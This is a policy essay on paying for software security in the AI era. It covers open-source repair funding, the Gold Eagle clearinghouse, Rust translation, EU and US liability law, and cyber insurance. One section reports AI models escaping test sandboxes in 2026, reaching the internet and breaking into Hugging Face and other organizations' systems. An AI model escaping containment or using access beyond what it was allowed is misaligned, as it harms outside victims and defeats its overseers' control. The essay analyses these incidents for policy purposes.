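Using the tools after the contest has been harder than releasing them. The teams built their systems for the contest's cloud setup, and members of Team Atlanta later had to create a separate framework, OSS-CRS, to run them elsewhere. Trail of Bits released a version of its system that works on a laptop. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside $1.4 million to help teams bring the technology into critical infrastructure, about 5% of what they spent on prizes. That seems too little, given how much of the cost of security comes after a flaw is found.

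### Operation Patchlight

IFP's plan is much larger. It asks for $2.4 billion over three years from government, donors and industry, plus a separate commitment from AI companies:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Finding and repairing flaws in open-source code | $100 million in 2025, $300 million in 2026, $1 billion in 2027 |
| Grants for AI tools that help operators of critical infrastructure | $1 billion |
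| Free or cheap AI from AI companies to run such tools | $1 billion a year for five years |

IFP adds to the free-rider argument that a criminal can make millions from one ransomware attack, while the gain from repairing the flaw is spread over many users. It also notes that free models would not be enough, because many maintainers are too busy to use them. Its open-source budget therefore pays people to choose the most important projects, inspect flaws and patches, and talk to maintainers. The second part would develop an assistant for the lone administrator at a hospital or power plant. If a patch conflicted with existing software, the assistant would suggest changes to make the two work together.

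The plan proposes attracting AI companies with incentives such as faster approval of data center sites. Olson's argument suggests that companies need a reason to contribute beyond their own stake in secure software, and these incentives would give them one.

OpenAI's $1 billion gift matches what IFP's plan sought from all AI companies combined in a year. There has been no comparable government funding, which the plan relied on to pay for people.

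The budget for repairs may also grow too fast. At the average size of Alpha-Omega's grants, $1 billion would pay for about 3,400 grants in one year, while Alpha-Omega made just over 70 in its first four years. There probably aren't enough people who know the important code to use that much money so quickly. Raising the budget more slowly, and spending part of the early money on training maintainers, would waste less.

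### The Great Refactor

Fixing flaws one at a time does not prevent new ones of the same kind. About 70% of the vulnerabilities in programs written in C and C++ are memory errors, according to IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025). The Rust language prevents most of them because its compiler (the program that turns source code into a form computers can run) rejects code that might misuse memory. IFP proposes a focused research organization that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030. The government would pay $50–75 million of the $100 million cost, and technology companies would pay most of the rest.

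The organization would look for widely used libraries that have few resources but enough tests to check whether a translation behaves like the original. IFP prefers an independent nonprofit to another government program because a nonprofit could hire more easily, accept private money and change direction as AI improves.

IFP estimates that the work would save about $2 billion. It assumes that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, and that each exploited one causes $4.8 million in losses. Preventing a memory flaw therefore saves

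$3,000 + 0.005 × $4.8 million = $27,000.

The $2 billion figure would require the translated code to contain about 74,000 memory flaws. If these are 70% of all vulnerabilities, the code would have about 106,000 in total, or roughly one per thousand lines. IFP never states this rate, and it looks high for vulnerabilities, as opposed to ordinary bugs.

The project could still be a good investment. If each memory flaw costs $27,000, the project would pay for itself by preventing 3,700 of them, or one in every 27,000 lines of code. But this assumes that everyone switches to the new version. If the switch removed only a tenth of the expected losses, the project would have to prevent one flaw in every 2,700 lines to break even. The benefit also shrinks if AI scanners find and fix many of the same flaws in the old code first, which is much more likely now than when IFP wrote the proposal.

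Checking the translations would be the hard part. To read all 100 million lines in five years, 50 engineers working 220 days a year would each have to review about 1,800 lines a day. The plan therefore depends on automated tests being good enough that people can read only the riskiest parts. IFP acknowledges that existing tests may not be enough to show that two versions of a program are equivalent.

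A bug that appeared after the proposal supports this caution, because it shows how a rewrite can harm security without any memory error. In October 2025, Ubuntu, a popular version of the Linux operating system, replaced its standard set of basic commands with a Rust rewrite that volunteers had developed over many years. An error in one command stopped some computers from checking automatically for software updates, including security updates. Ubuntu fixed it quickly, and a memory-safe program with such a bug may still be safer than the old one.

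A cheaper alternative is to write new code in memory-safe languages and leave most of the old code alone. IFP cites Android, where Google mainly used this approach to reduce memory errors from 76% to 24% of vulnerabilities over six years. The approach works for products with a steady flow of new code but does much less for finished libraries that nobody is adding to, so a public translation project would make most sense for those libraries.

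### The American position in late 2026

CISA would be the natural agency to run programs like these, but it has been shrinking. It has lost almost a third of its workforce and $134 million of its budget since President Trump took office, according to *After Attacks in Jersey, Gottheimer Announces Bipartisan Federal Actions*, a 2026 release from the office of Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman. The release adds that the administration planned to cut another $700 million and 860 staff. The federal program that gives states and towns cybersecurity grants had received no new money for more than a year.

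**Gold Eagle.** In June 2026 Trump ordered the government to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. It opened in July as Gold Eagle, using the government's "existing authorities and resources" (White House, 2026). Companies and researchers can send in reports. Software and analysts then remove duplicates, check which flaws are real, rank them and pass them to whoever can fix them. The Treasury Department leads the work, with CISA and the Pentagon, and participation is voluntary.

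Such a clearinghouse could save maintainers a lot of time. Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that it could turn "AI noise into defensive signal" if run well. The government also knows things companies don't, such as which industries foreign hackers are targeting, and could use this to tell people which patches to install first.

But Moussouris doubts that the Carnegie Mellon University center that would review the reports can afford enough analysts, so reports might wait weeks or months. She also argues that Treasury lacks both experience in this work and the trust of maintainers. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she adds that a central office can't set one order of repairs that is right for both a hospital and a bank.

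A collection of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to spies and criminals. *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that a cyber incident in November hit systems at FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that tracks financial crime. The incident doesn't show that Gold Eagle is insecure, but it could discourage companies from sending Treasury a list of their weaknesses. Reporting flaws could also expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits, a lawyer warns in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). The law that protects companies when they share threat information was on a temporary extension when Gold Eagle opened.

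In late July 2026, hackers attacked about thirty water systems in Minnesota within 48 hours, and then others in at least eleven more states. On August 31, the Trump administration started Project Watershed 250, a pilot that connects Texas water utilities with security companies that look for weaknesses and strengthen defenses. It is due to last six months, although Cybersecurity Dive reports 60 days. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) lists thirteen companies providing services, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos.

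Starks (2026) reports in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* that the companies volunteered and that the pilot has no significant budget of its own. It is therefore closer to an organized donation than to public funding. The government could still learn a good deal from it about what small utilities need. The administration wants to expand the pilot nationwide, but volunteer help from thirteen companies may not be enough for the country's roughly 150,000 public water systems.

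Gottheimer and four colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act in the House on September 21. Under the bill, CISA would buy AI for operators of critical infrastructure and help them use it, giving priority to small, rural, nonprofit and publicly owned organizations. The bill would authorize $100 million for 2027 to 2031, but Congress would have to provide the money in a separate vote. If the House and Senate don't both pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

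The bill's $100 million over five years is less than the $134 million that CISA has already lost. If each utility needed $50,000 a year in AI and expert help, the program could support 400 utilities at a time. Giving small organizations priority makes sense, because large ones are more likely to buy such tools anyway.

The AI may not be what those utilities need most, though. By Gottheimer's own account, the attackers found pumps and treatment equipment connected directly to the internet, logged in and locked the operators out. CISA found critical vulnerabilities in more than one in ten water systems, and more than 80% of those vulnerabilities involved software flaws discovered before 2017. Operators don't need a frontier model to find flaws that old. Nicole Tisdale, in testimony to a House science subcommittee, recommended both AI tools for small utilities and "circuit riders", experts who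 would travel between rural utilities. The circuit riders would probably do more good for this kind of problem.

Other bills offer more money or pay for different work:

| Bill | What it would pay for | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Water Cyber Shield Act | $300 million a year to help water utilities | Introduced in the Senate |
| Rural and municipal utilities bill | $250 million over five years for electric utilities' cybersecurity | Passed by the House |
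| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | CISA grants to developers of critical open-source packages | Introduced in the House |

The figures come from SecurityWeek's *US Water Systems Get Cyber Boost From New Senate Bill* and the Office of Rep. Miller-Meeks. The third bill, which Cybersecurity Dive describes, comes closest to funding repair directly. Its grants could pay for patching and routine maintenance, and it would require AI companies to give the developers access to advanced models. But it is part of a 269-page bill that is controversial because it would also override state AI laws.

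In November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the administration for a national effort on defensive AI. They pointed out that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). Policymakers in Washington largely agree about the danger, but most of the funding is in bills that have not yet passed.

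### Why countries free-ride on each other

Germany started paying to maintain open-source software well before AI companies began scanning it. Its Sovereign Tech Fund opened in 2022 with money from the economics ministry and is now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency. By late 2024 the fund had put more than €23 million into about 60 projects, including €686,400 for the FreeBSD operating system. The agency also pays some maintainers directly through a fellowship.

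The German program is small, but it pays for the time of people who know the code, which American programs in 2026 mostly leave out. That time becomes more valuable as AI finds more flaws.

When a government pays to improve FreeBSD, most of the benefit goes abroad, because anyone in the world can install it. If each country's share of the losses from insecure software matches its share of the world economy, Germany bears about 4% of them, and each euro it spends must prevent €25 of harm worldwide for Germany to break even. The United States, with about a quarter of the world economy, breaks even at $4 of harm prevented per dollar. Governments that consider only their own interest will therefore stop funding this work too early, and those with small economies will stop first.

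Software makers and governments around the world relied on the CVE program, a vulnerability catalog that American taxpayers paid for, and had little reason to contribute while that funding continued. In May 2025, a month after the program nearly closed, the European Union opened its own vulnerability database. The EU had already been planning the database, which duplicates some of the CVE program's work but also protects against its loss.

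Joint funding reduces free-riding because the funders together receive more of the benefit. The EU has about 17% of the world economy, so spending a euro is worthwhile for it if that prevents about €6 of harm worldwide, compared with €25 for Germany alone. A 2025 study commissioned by the software platform GitHub proposed an EU fund modeled on the German one, with at least €350 million over seven years. Countries can also have selfish reasons to pay early. A government that funds a software library has some influence over which problems its maintainers address first, and can ask them to start with the software its own hospitals run.

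### Where public money can go wrong

Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, said of Gold Eagle that "there's no need for the government to step in here", because the private sector was doing well. Three private projects to coordinate the handling of flaws had started within weeks of Gold Eagle: the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat. Public money adds nothing if it only replaces what such projects would have spent. But Stamos also wanted the government to restaff CISA and rebuild its partnerships, so he objected more to duplication than to public spending.

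Displacement is a bigger risk for IFP's $1 billion in tool grants, because investors are already putting a lot of money into AI security startups. If 60 cents of every grant dollar replaced money that investors would have provided, each additional dollar of tool development would cost taxpayers $2.50. The government can lower that figure by funding tools for customers whom investors ignore, such as hospitals that need a patching assistant for old equipment. Paying maintainers of neglected code carries the least risk of displacement, as it does with private gifts.

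Officials may also choose badly, and in AI even a good choice can become outdated within months. A specialized flaw-finding system that won a grant in 2025 would have had to compete with Mythos by spring 2026. *The Great Refactor* similarly advises against spending heavily on specialized translation tools that general models are likely to overtake. Public money is safer when spent on things that become more useful as models improve, such as good tests, lists of which systems depend on which libraries, and people who can judge a patch.

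Vendors have an incentive to shape these programs. A water utility that spends six months setting up a free product and training its one technician to use it will find it hard to leave when the vendor starts charging. Having thirteen companies in the Texas pilot helps only if utilities can compare them. As a safeguard, IFP's plan would let any tool that passed a light accreditation process use the AI companies' free capacity, even if its maker had not won an earlier grant. Texas could add another safeguard by publishing what each product achieved and what it would cost after the pilot.

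The best-supported objection is that governments will pay to find flaws that nobody repairs. Suppose it costs $200 to find and confirm a flaw and $2,000 to repair it. A $1 million program that splits its budget equally will find 2,500 flaws and repair 250. If it spends 91% on repair, it will find and repair about 450. If AI cuts the cost of finding a flaw to $20, the program with the equal split will find 25,000 flaws but still repair only 250.

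Gold Eagle sorts vulnerability reports but doesn't pay for repairs. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Muncaster (2026), *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, that "coordination does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources" that repairs require. He noted that federal agencies already miss deadlines for fixing flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. To pay for repairs, Moussouris would fund maintainers and require software companies to spend a share of their profits on the open-source libraries they use. This requirement would work like the $500 tax in the library example, except that people who don't use the library wouldn't have to contribute.

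Moussouris also urged the government to measure repair rates and times before Gold Eagle got under way, since otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were skeptical of the plan CISA published in September, partly because the agency had not released the baseline figures. The Texas pilot could easily do better. If more utilities apply than the companies can serve at once, Texas could choose the first group by lottery and compare that group's unrepaired flaws and service interruptions with those of the utilities still waiting.

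## Liability, product rules and insurance as ways to charge for insecurity

Governments can also make insecurity expensive for whoever could have prevented it. Courts award damages, regulators fine companies that break security rules, and insurers charge careless customers more. These methods need much less public money than grants, and they can give a company a financial reason to buy defensive AI even when it mostly protects other people.

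### How paying for harm changes the choice of care

Suppose a company sells a program that has a 1% chance each year of a breach costing its customers $10 million. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, and a $20,000 AI scan would remove nearly all of it. The company gains nothing by paying for the scan if its customers bear the loss, but if it has to compensate them, the scan cuts its expected payments by almost $100,000 a year.

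The law can put this pressure on the company in several ways:

| Rule | When the company pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It caused harm by failing to take reasonable care | A court has to decide what was reasonable |
| Strict liability | It caused harm, however careful it was | Customers who expect compensation may take less care themselves |
| Required standard | It broke a security rule, even if nobody suffered | The rule may fall behind the technology |
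| Safe harbor | It caused harm and did not follow a list of approved practices | Nobody has a reason to do more than the list requires |

Negligence and strict liability often lead to the same precautions. If the scan cuts the chance of a breach from 1% to 0.1%, the company should buy it under either rule. The rules differ in who bears the remaining $10,000 of expected harm. Under negligence the customers do, because the company was careful. Under strict liability the company does, so it has to raise its price or stop selling a product that earns too little to cover the risk. Strict liability therefore affects how much risky activity companies take on, as well as how carefully they do it.

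### The Hand formula and cheap AI scanning

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard to look after it. Under his formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of that harm. For the program above, *P* × *L* is 1% × $10 million, or $100,000. The company isn't negligent if it declines to pay human experts $400,000 to search the code, but it is negligent if it skips the same search when AI can do it for $20,000.

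The formula gives this answer only if the scan leads to repairs, and *B* has to include their cost. Suppose the scan costs $20,000, and checking and fixing everything the AI reported would cost another $90,000. The total of $110,000 exceeds the expected harm, so the law would not require the company to do all of it. But if one flaw accounted for half of the risk and cost $9,000 to fix, the scan and that one repair would together cost $29,000 and prevent $50,000 of expected harm. The company would be negligent if it didn't do at least that much.

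A company that doesn't scan its code may be liable for negligence even if its competitors don't scan theirs either. In a 1932 case, tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio weather report would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied their crews with radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand's court still held these owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Courts could eventually apply the same reasoning to software companies that don't use AI scanning.

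Cheap scanning would also make negligence easier to prove. A customer's expert could run an AI model on the version of the program that attackers broke into and show the court that the model finds the flaw for a few dollars. Courts should treat such demonstrations with some care, because an expert who knows where the flaw is can point the model at the right file, and a model from 2027 may find flaws that no model could have found in 2025. The fair test is to run a model that was available at the time on the whole program and count the false alarms.

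Some lawyers will worry that a scan produces a list of unrepaired flaws that a plaintiff can use against the company. This is a real reason not to scan when scanning is expensive and optional, but it weakens as scanning gets cheaper, because failing to scan is then negligent in itself.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In the 1970s the legal scholar Guido Calabresi popularized the idea that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. If 10,000 customers would each have to spend $100 to protect themselves against a product flaw that the maker could remove for $20,000, the maker should pay for the harm the flaw causes.

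Who should bear the loss can change once a patch exists, because then only the customer can install it. Making Microsoft pay for all the damage from WannaCry, for example, would have given hospitals and other customers less reason to install the patch it had already released. Courts can divide the loss in such cases, but they must then judge how hard the patch was to install.

Liability is even harder to assign for open-source software. Its maintainers know the code best and can often fix it most cheaply, but they earn nothing from it. If they had to pay for the damage, many would stop publishing. The businesses that build products from the code can afford to pay, and European lawmakers have mostly put the responsibility on them.

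### Two European laws

The European Union now has a law that fines makers of insecure products and another that helps injured people sue them.

| | Cyber Resilience Act | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | Regulators, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Injured people, in court |
| Who must comply | Makers of hardware and software, with lighter duties for importers and sellers | Makers of products, including software and AI systems |
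| Start | Reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and most others begin on December 11, 2027 | Products that reach the market after December 8, 2026 |
| Free open-source software | Exempt if its makers don't make money from it | Exempt if its makers supply it non-commercially |

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) responds to widespread flaws that makers are slow to patch and to buyers' inability to tell which products are secure. Healey and colleagues explain the second problem with the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars, where buyers won't pay extra for a good car because they can't distinguish it from a bad one. Software buyers likewise choose on price, so makers have little reason to spend money on security.

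From December 2027, makers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, test them regularly, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. The testing requirement matters because a ban on known flaws alone would reward makers for not looking for them.

The reporting duties are already in force. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) explains that makers must report exploited flaws even in old products they no longer support, although the act doesn't require them to search those products for flaws. Most of the act's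 other duties won't apply to products sold before December 2027 unless the maker substantially modifies them, so millions of insecure cameras and routers will stay in use.

The act has a category for organizations, such as some foundations, that provide lasting support for open-source software meant for commercial use. These "stewards" must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report exploited flaws, but they don't face fines. Volunteers who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the act.

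The most promising rule for open-source repair requires a company that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product to tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. Without this rule, the company could repair its own copy without telling anyone and leave the component's other users exposed.

The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people harmed by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The law firm Reed Smith notes that a missing security update can count as a defect and that companies can't use a contract to escape liability. A maker also can't avoid paying just because a criminal exploited the flaw. Claimants can recover for injury, damaged property and lost personal data.

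The directive protects individuals, though, and doesn't cover most business losses. A patient injured by a hospital's failed equipment may have a claim against the maker, but the hospital can't use the directive to recover income lost when it has to close wards. Attacks that mainly disrupt businesses, such as NotPetya, would therefore fall largely outside it.

Each EU country has to put the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026, and several will be late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), in late summer three countries had finished, twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps and five had made no visible progress. Germany's rules will cover apps and AI systems from December 9, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). A committee of Sweden's parliament backed a law that would start on January 1. Austria's government had not sent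 a bill to parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). People in countries that miss the deadline will at first rely mainly on the old rules, since a directive doesn't normally bind private companies until it becomes national law.

A business that builds a free component into its product is liable if the component is defective, but the volunteer who wrote it is not. This gives businesses a stronger reason to repair shared code, but it doesn't remove the free-rider problem. In the library example, even if liability to customers raised each firm's saving from $2,000 to $10,000, no firm would pay for the $500,000 repair alone, so they would still need a way to share the cost.

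### The American approach

American software companies have mostly avoided paying for insecurity. Healey and colleagues point out that people who use a program typically give up the right to sue in its lengthy terms of service. Outsiders never agreed to those terms, but American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

In its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, the Biden administration said the market had failed and asked Congress to make software companies liable when they don't take reasonable precautions. The law would have stopped companies with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, and given a safe harbor to companies that followed good development practices. Congress never passed such a law.

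CISA instead asked companies to promise improvements. In May 2024, 68 companies signed its pledge to make products secure by design, meaning makers build in security instead of leaving it to customers. They promised to work toward seven goals within a year, including fewer default passwords and wider use of two-factor authentication. The pledge helped buyers know what to ask for, but companies faced no penalty for ignoring it, and those with the worst products had the least reason to sign.

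The Trump administration then reduced the pressure on suppliers. In June 2025 it dropped a plan to require companies that sell software to the government to send CISA evidence of secure development. Its June 2026 order on AI focuses on attackers, directing prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

American customers may still benefit from Europe's rules. A company that has to fix a flaw for its European customers will usually send the same update everywhere, because maintaining two versions of a program costs more than maintaining one.

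### A mandate for infrastructure operators

Rules for software makers don't ensure that customers such as hospitals install patches. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 therefore requires operators of essential services, such as power, water, transport and healthcare, to manage their security risks, including those from suppliers, and to report serious incidents. The most important operators face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Countries can also make operators buy products that are more secure than the Cyber Resilience Act requires.

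NIS2 exempts most organizations with fewer than 50 employees, which spares them costs they might not be able to meet but leaves many small utilities uncovered. The closest American law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, is less demanding because it requires operators to report incidents within three days but not to prevent them.

A mandate doesn't provide funding, but many utilities can pass the cost on to their customers if regulators allow it. A water utility with 4,000 customers that needs $50,000 a year for monitoring would have to charge each customer $12.50 a year. Healey and colleagues report that the 2023 strategy urged regulators to allow such charges in poorly funded sectors. These charges suit a public good fairly well, because all customers share the protection and none can avoid paying for it.

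### When models broke out of their tests

In July 2026, AI companies themselves became the source of the harm. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. The sandbox had one link to the outside, through another company's software, and on July 9 the models found a flaw in that software and reached the internet. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), two days later they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took about 17,000 actions there in under two days. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three other organizations during tests that a setup error had left connected to the internet. Two of those organizations hadn't noticed.

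The principle of the cheapest avoider is unusually easy to apply to sandbox escapes during tests. Only the company running a test knows it is happening, and the company can check the sandbox before starting. Suppose a test has a 2% chance of an escape that would cause $10 million of harm, and an independent check costing $30,000 would halve that chance. The check would prevent $100,000 of expected harm, so omitting it would be negligent. In an August letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states similarly complained that the company had failed to confirm that its isolated environment was in fact isolated.

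A court will normally find a company negligent only if the company could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI might argue that nothing like this had happened before. The next AI company whose models escape will find that argument much harder to make because, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes, repeated incidents make foreseeability easier to show.

Existing computer-crime law is a poorer fit. Cohen and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could call it reckless to switch off safeguards while leaving an outside connection open. But the federal provision they cite covers a person who intentionally enters a computer without permission and then recklessly causes damage. Nobody told the agents to target Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would first have to show that somebody intended the entry. Cohen and colleagues also cite the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, who was convicted over a program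 that spread across the early internet, but Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers.

California law may be more useful to plaintiffs. Since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system has not been able to defend itself in the state's courts by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a legal nonprofit relied on this law when it sued OpenAI in September. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". In November, California's attorney general also sued OpenAI, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of obstructing the state's investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

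Hugging Face has no plans to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to commit $100 million and publish the records of what its agents did, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Victims often have reasons not to sue a large company they may want to work with, which weakens any system that relies on private lawsuits.

### Whether AI developers should pay for what their models make possible

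Deciding who should pay is much harder when a customer's agent causes harm or a criminal misuses a model. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists four candidates: the model's maker, the cloud provider, the business that customized the agent and the person who gave it the task. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, though companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share.

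Some lawyers would go further and treat advanced AI like explosives or dangerous animals, whose owners are strictly liable because no amount of care makes them safe. Porcaro argues for this in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), but acknowledges that the data known to have been taken in the OpenAI break-ins was fairly harmless. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that American courts would agree if they see AI as socially useful. He expects plaintiffs to have to prove negligence, but thinks that standard can still push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security.

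Strict liability for misuse can also discourage a developer from releasing a model that does more good than harm. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $30 million, enable attacks costing $40 million, and give defenders $100 million of benefits that they don't pay for. Society would gain $90 million, including the developer's profit. But a developer that had to pay for all the attacks would lose $10 million, so it wouldn't release the model. A negligence rule avoids this outcome if courts require only sensible safeguards. Strict liability combined with a subsidy for the defensive benefits would also avoid it, though someone would have to measure those benefits.

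This problem doesn't excuse careless tests, because a developer can check its sandbox without taking anything away from defenders. The case for strict liability is good when a company's own agents escape its control, and weaker when a stranger misuses a model that the company released with reasonable safeguards.

Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies to enter their customers' businesses. Developers might stop publishing open models because they can't supervise the people who download them. A company that must pay for its customers' mistakes might prefer to run the service itself.

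Investigators may never find out which model helped with a particular attack, or whether the criminals would have succeeded without it. A levy avoids this problem because developers pay in advance. The United States did this for oil spills, taxing each barrel to fill a fund that pays for cleanup when the polluter can't or won't. A levy on frontier developers could similarly pay maintainers to repair open-source code.

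A levy gives developers a reason to be careful only if careful developers pay less. If every developer pays 1% of its revenue, spending an extra $5 million on safeguards doesn't lower a developer's bill. If proving its safeguards to independent auditors could cut that bill from $20 million to $10 million, the same $5 million would be a good investment. But it is hard to design an audit that measures safety and that developers can't easily game. A flat levy could still raise money for defense while liability discouraged carelessness.

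Politicians in the European Union and the United States are considering liability for AI developers. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new rules in October 2026, while center-right members said the AI Act was enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that U.S. senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI.

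*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that legislators set the rules in advance instead of leaving them to the courts. That seems right, since companies can't respond to costs they can't predict, and a court case can take years while models change every few months.

### What cyber insurance can price

Insurance turns an uncertain future loss into a yearly bill. If an insurer charges a company $30,000 a year but only $20,000 if it uses two-factor authentication, the company can see immediately that the precaution saves it $10,000 a year. Insurers can also scan applicants' systems with AI, which lets them set prices without relying on what applicants tell them.

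Insurers do best with losses that are common enough to measure and that strike customers independently, such as ordinary data theft. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 2% chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $20 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total typically varies by about $4.4 million from year to year, so reserves of $35 million would cover the losses in almost any year.

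Now suppose all the companies run the same software, and the 2% is the chance that a single attack hits every one of them. The expected loss is still $20 million a year, but the insurer pays $1 billion about once in fifty years. Even a correlation of only 0.05 between any two companies' losses raises the typical variation from $4.4 million to about $32 million. Insurers respond by charging more, limiting what they pay, or excluding the largest events.

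The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion for its losses from the NotPetya cyberattack. Its insurers refused to pay under a war exclusion because they considered the attack an act of war by Russia. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, but by then Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed cyberattacks from new policies. Insurance is therefore weakest for attacks in which one company's insecurity harms the most other people.

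AI may make companies' losses more correlated, because many companies rely on the same few models for defense. Larry Clinton, head of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, wants the government to cover catastrophic losses that private insurers can't. Such a backstop would make insurance more widely available, but if the government charged too little for it, companies would again have less reason to prevent the worst attacks.

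Insurers can also sometimes solve the free-rider problem. An insurer that covered 300 of the thousand firms in the library example would avoid $600,000 in claims by paying $500,000 for the repair. It would have to act fast, because competition would probably make it pass on the savings when the policies renewed. The insurers of the other 700 firms would benefit without paying.

### When the bill never arrives

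Liability works only if the company expects to pay. In the first example, the company faced $100,000 a year in expected damages. If victims could prove their case only one time in five, it would expect to pay $20,000, so the $20,000 scan would no longer save it money. If the company also had only $2 million to lose, it could not pay the full $10 million in damages, and its expected payment would fall to $4,000.

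Liability is hard to prove in computer security because attackers hide their tracks, often use several flaws, and may sell stolen data that victims can't trace to a particular breach. The European directive deals with this partly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Finland and Sweden have proposed tests that are easier for victims to meet, which may conflict with the directive. Courts will sometimes hold the wrong company liable under these presumptions, but without them many careless companies would pay nothing.

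Compulsory insurance can help when a company is insolvent, since the insurer can pay what the company can't. Required standards help too, because a regulator can order a small company to fix a flaw before anyone gets hurt.

### Whether rules and insurance have improved security

American banks bore most losses from disputed withdrawals and had lower fraud, which remains some of the best evidence that liability changes behavior. But each loss was simple and one company was responsible for it, which is rare in attacks on shared software.

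Laws that require companies to tell people when their data has been stolen have had a modest effect. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared American states that adopted such laws at different times and estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%.

Safe harbors can excuse organizations that follow an approved practice but are still insecure. Most state laws, for example, excused organizations from notifying people if the lost data was encrypted. Another 2011 study, by Miller and Tucker, found no fall in publicized data losses at American hospitals that adopted encryption, and more cases involving dishonest staff or lost equipment. Encryption may have made the hospitals careless in other ways, or more careful hospitals may have both adopted encryption and reported more losses.

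Researchers at RUSI, the British defense institute, concluded in 2021 that insurance had done less to improve security than policymakers had hoped. Insurers later became stricter after heavy ransomware losses, and many began to require two-factor authentication. This probably helped, but its effect is hard to separate from that of everything else companies did in response to the same attacks.

The Cyber Resilience Act is too new to judge. A useful test would be to compare how quickly manufacturers patch covered products before and after December 2027, including products from companies that had never provided regular updates.

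Rules can also produce paperwork instead of safety. After the July break-ins, Cohen and colleagues advised AI companies to document every decision to reduce a safeguard, because a written risk assessment can be an effective defense against a charge of recklessness. The assessment protects outsiders if it makes somebody check the sandbox, but a company could write one without checking anything. Regulators and courts should therefore give more weight to test results than to policies, and AI has made the tests cheaper to run. A safe harbor could require a company to scan its code with a current model and fix the serious flaws within a set time. The safe harbor would need regular updates, or it would protect companies that kept using an outdated model.

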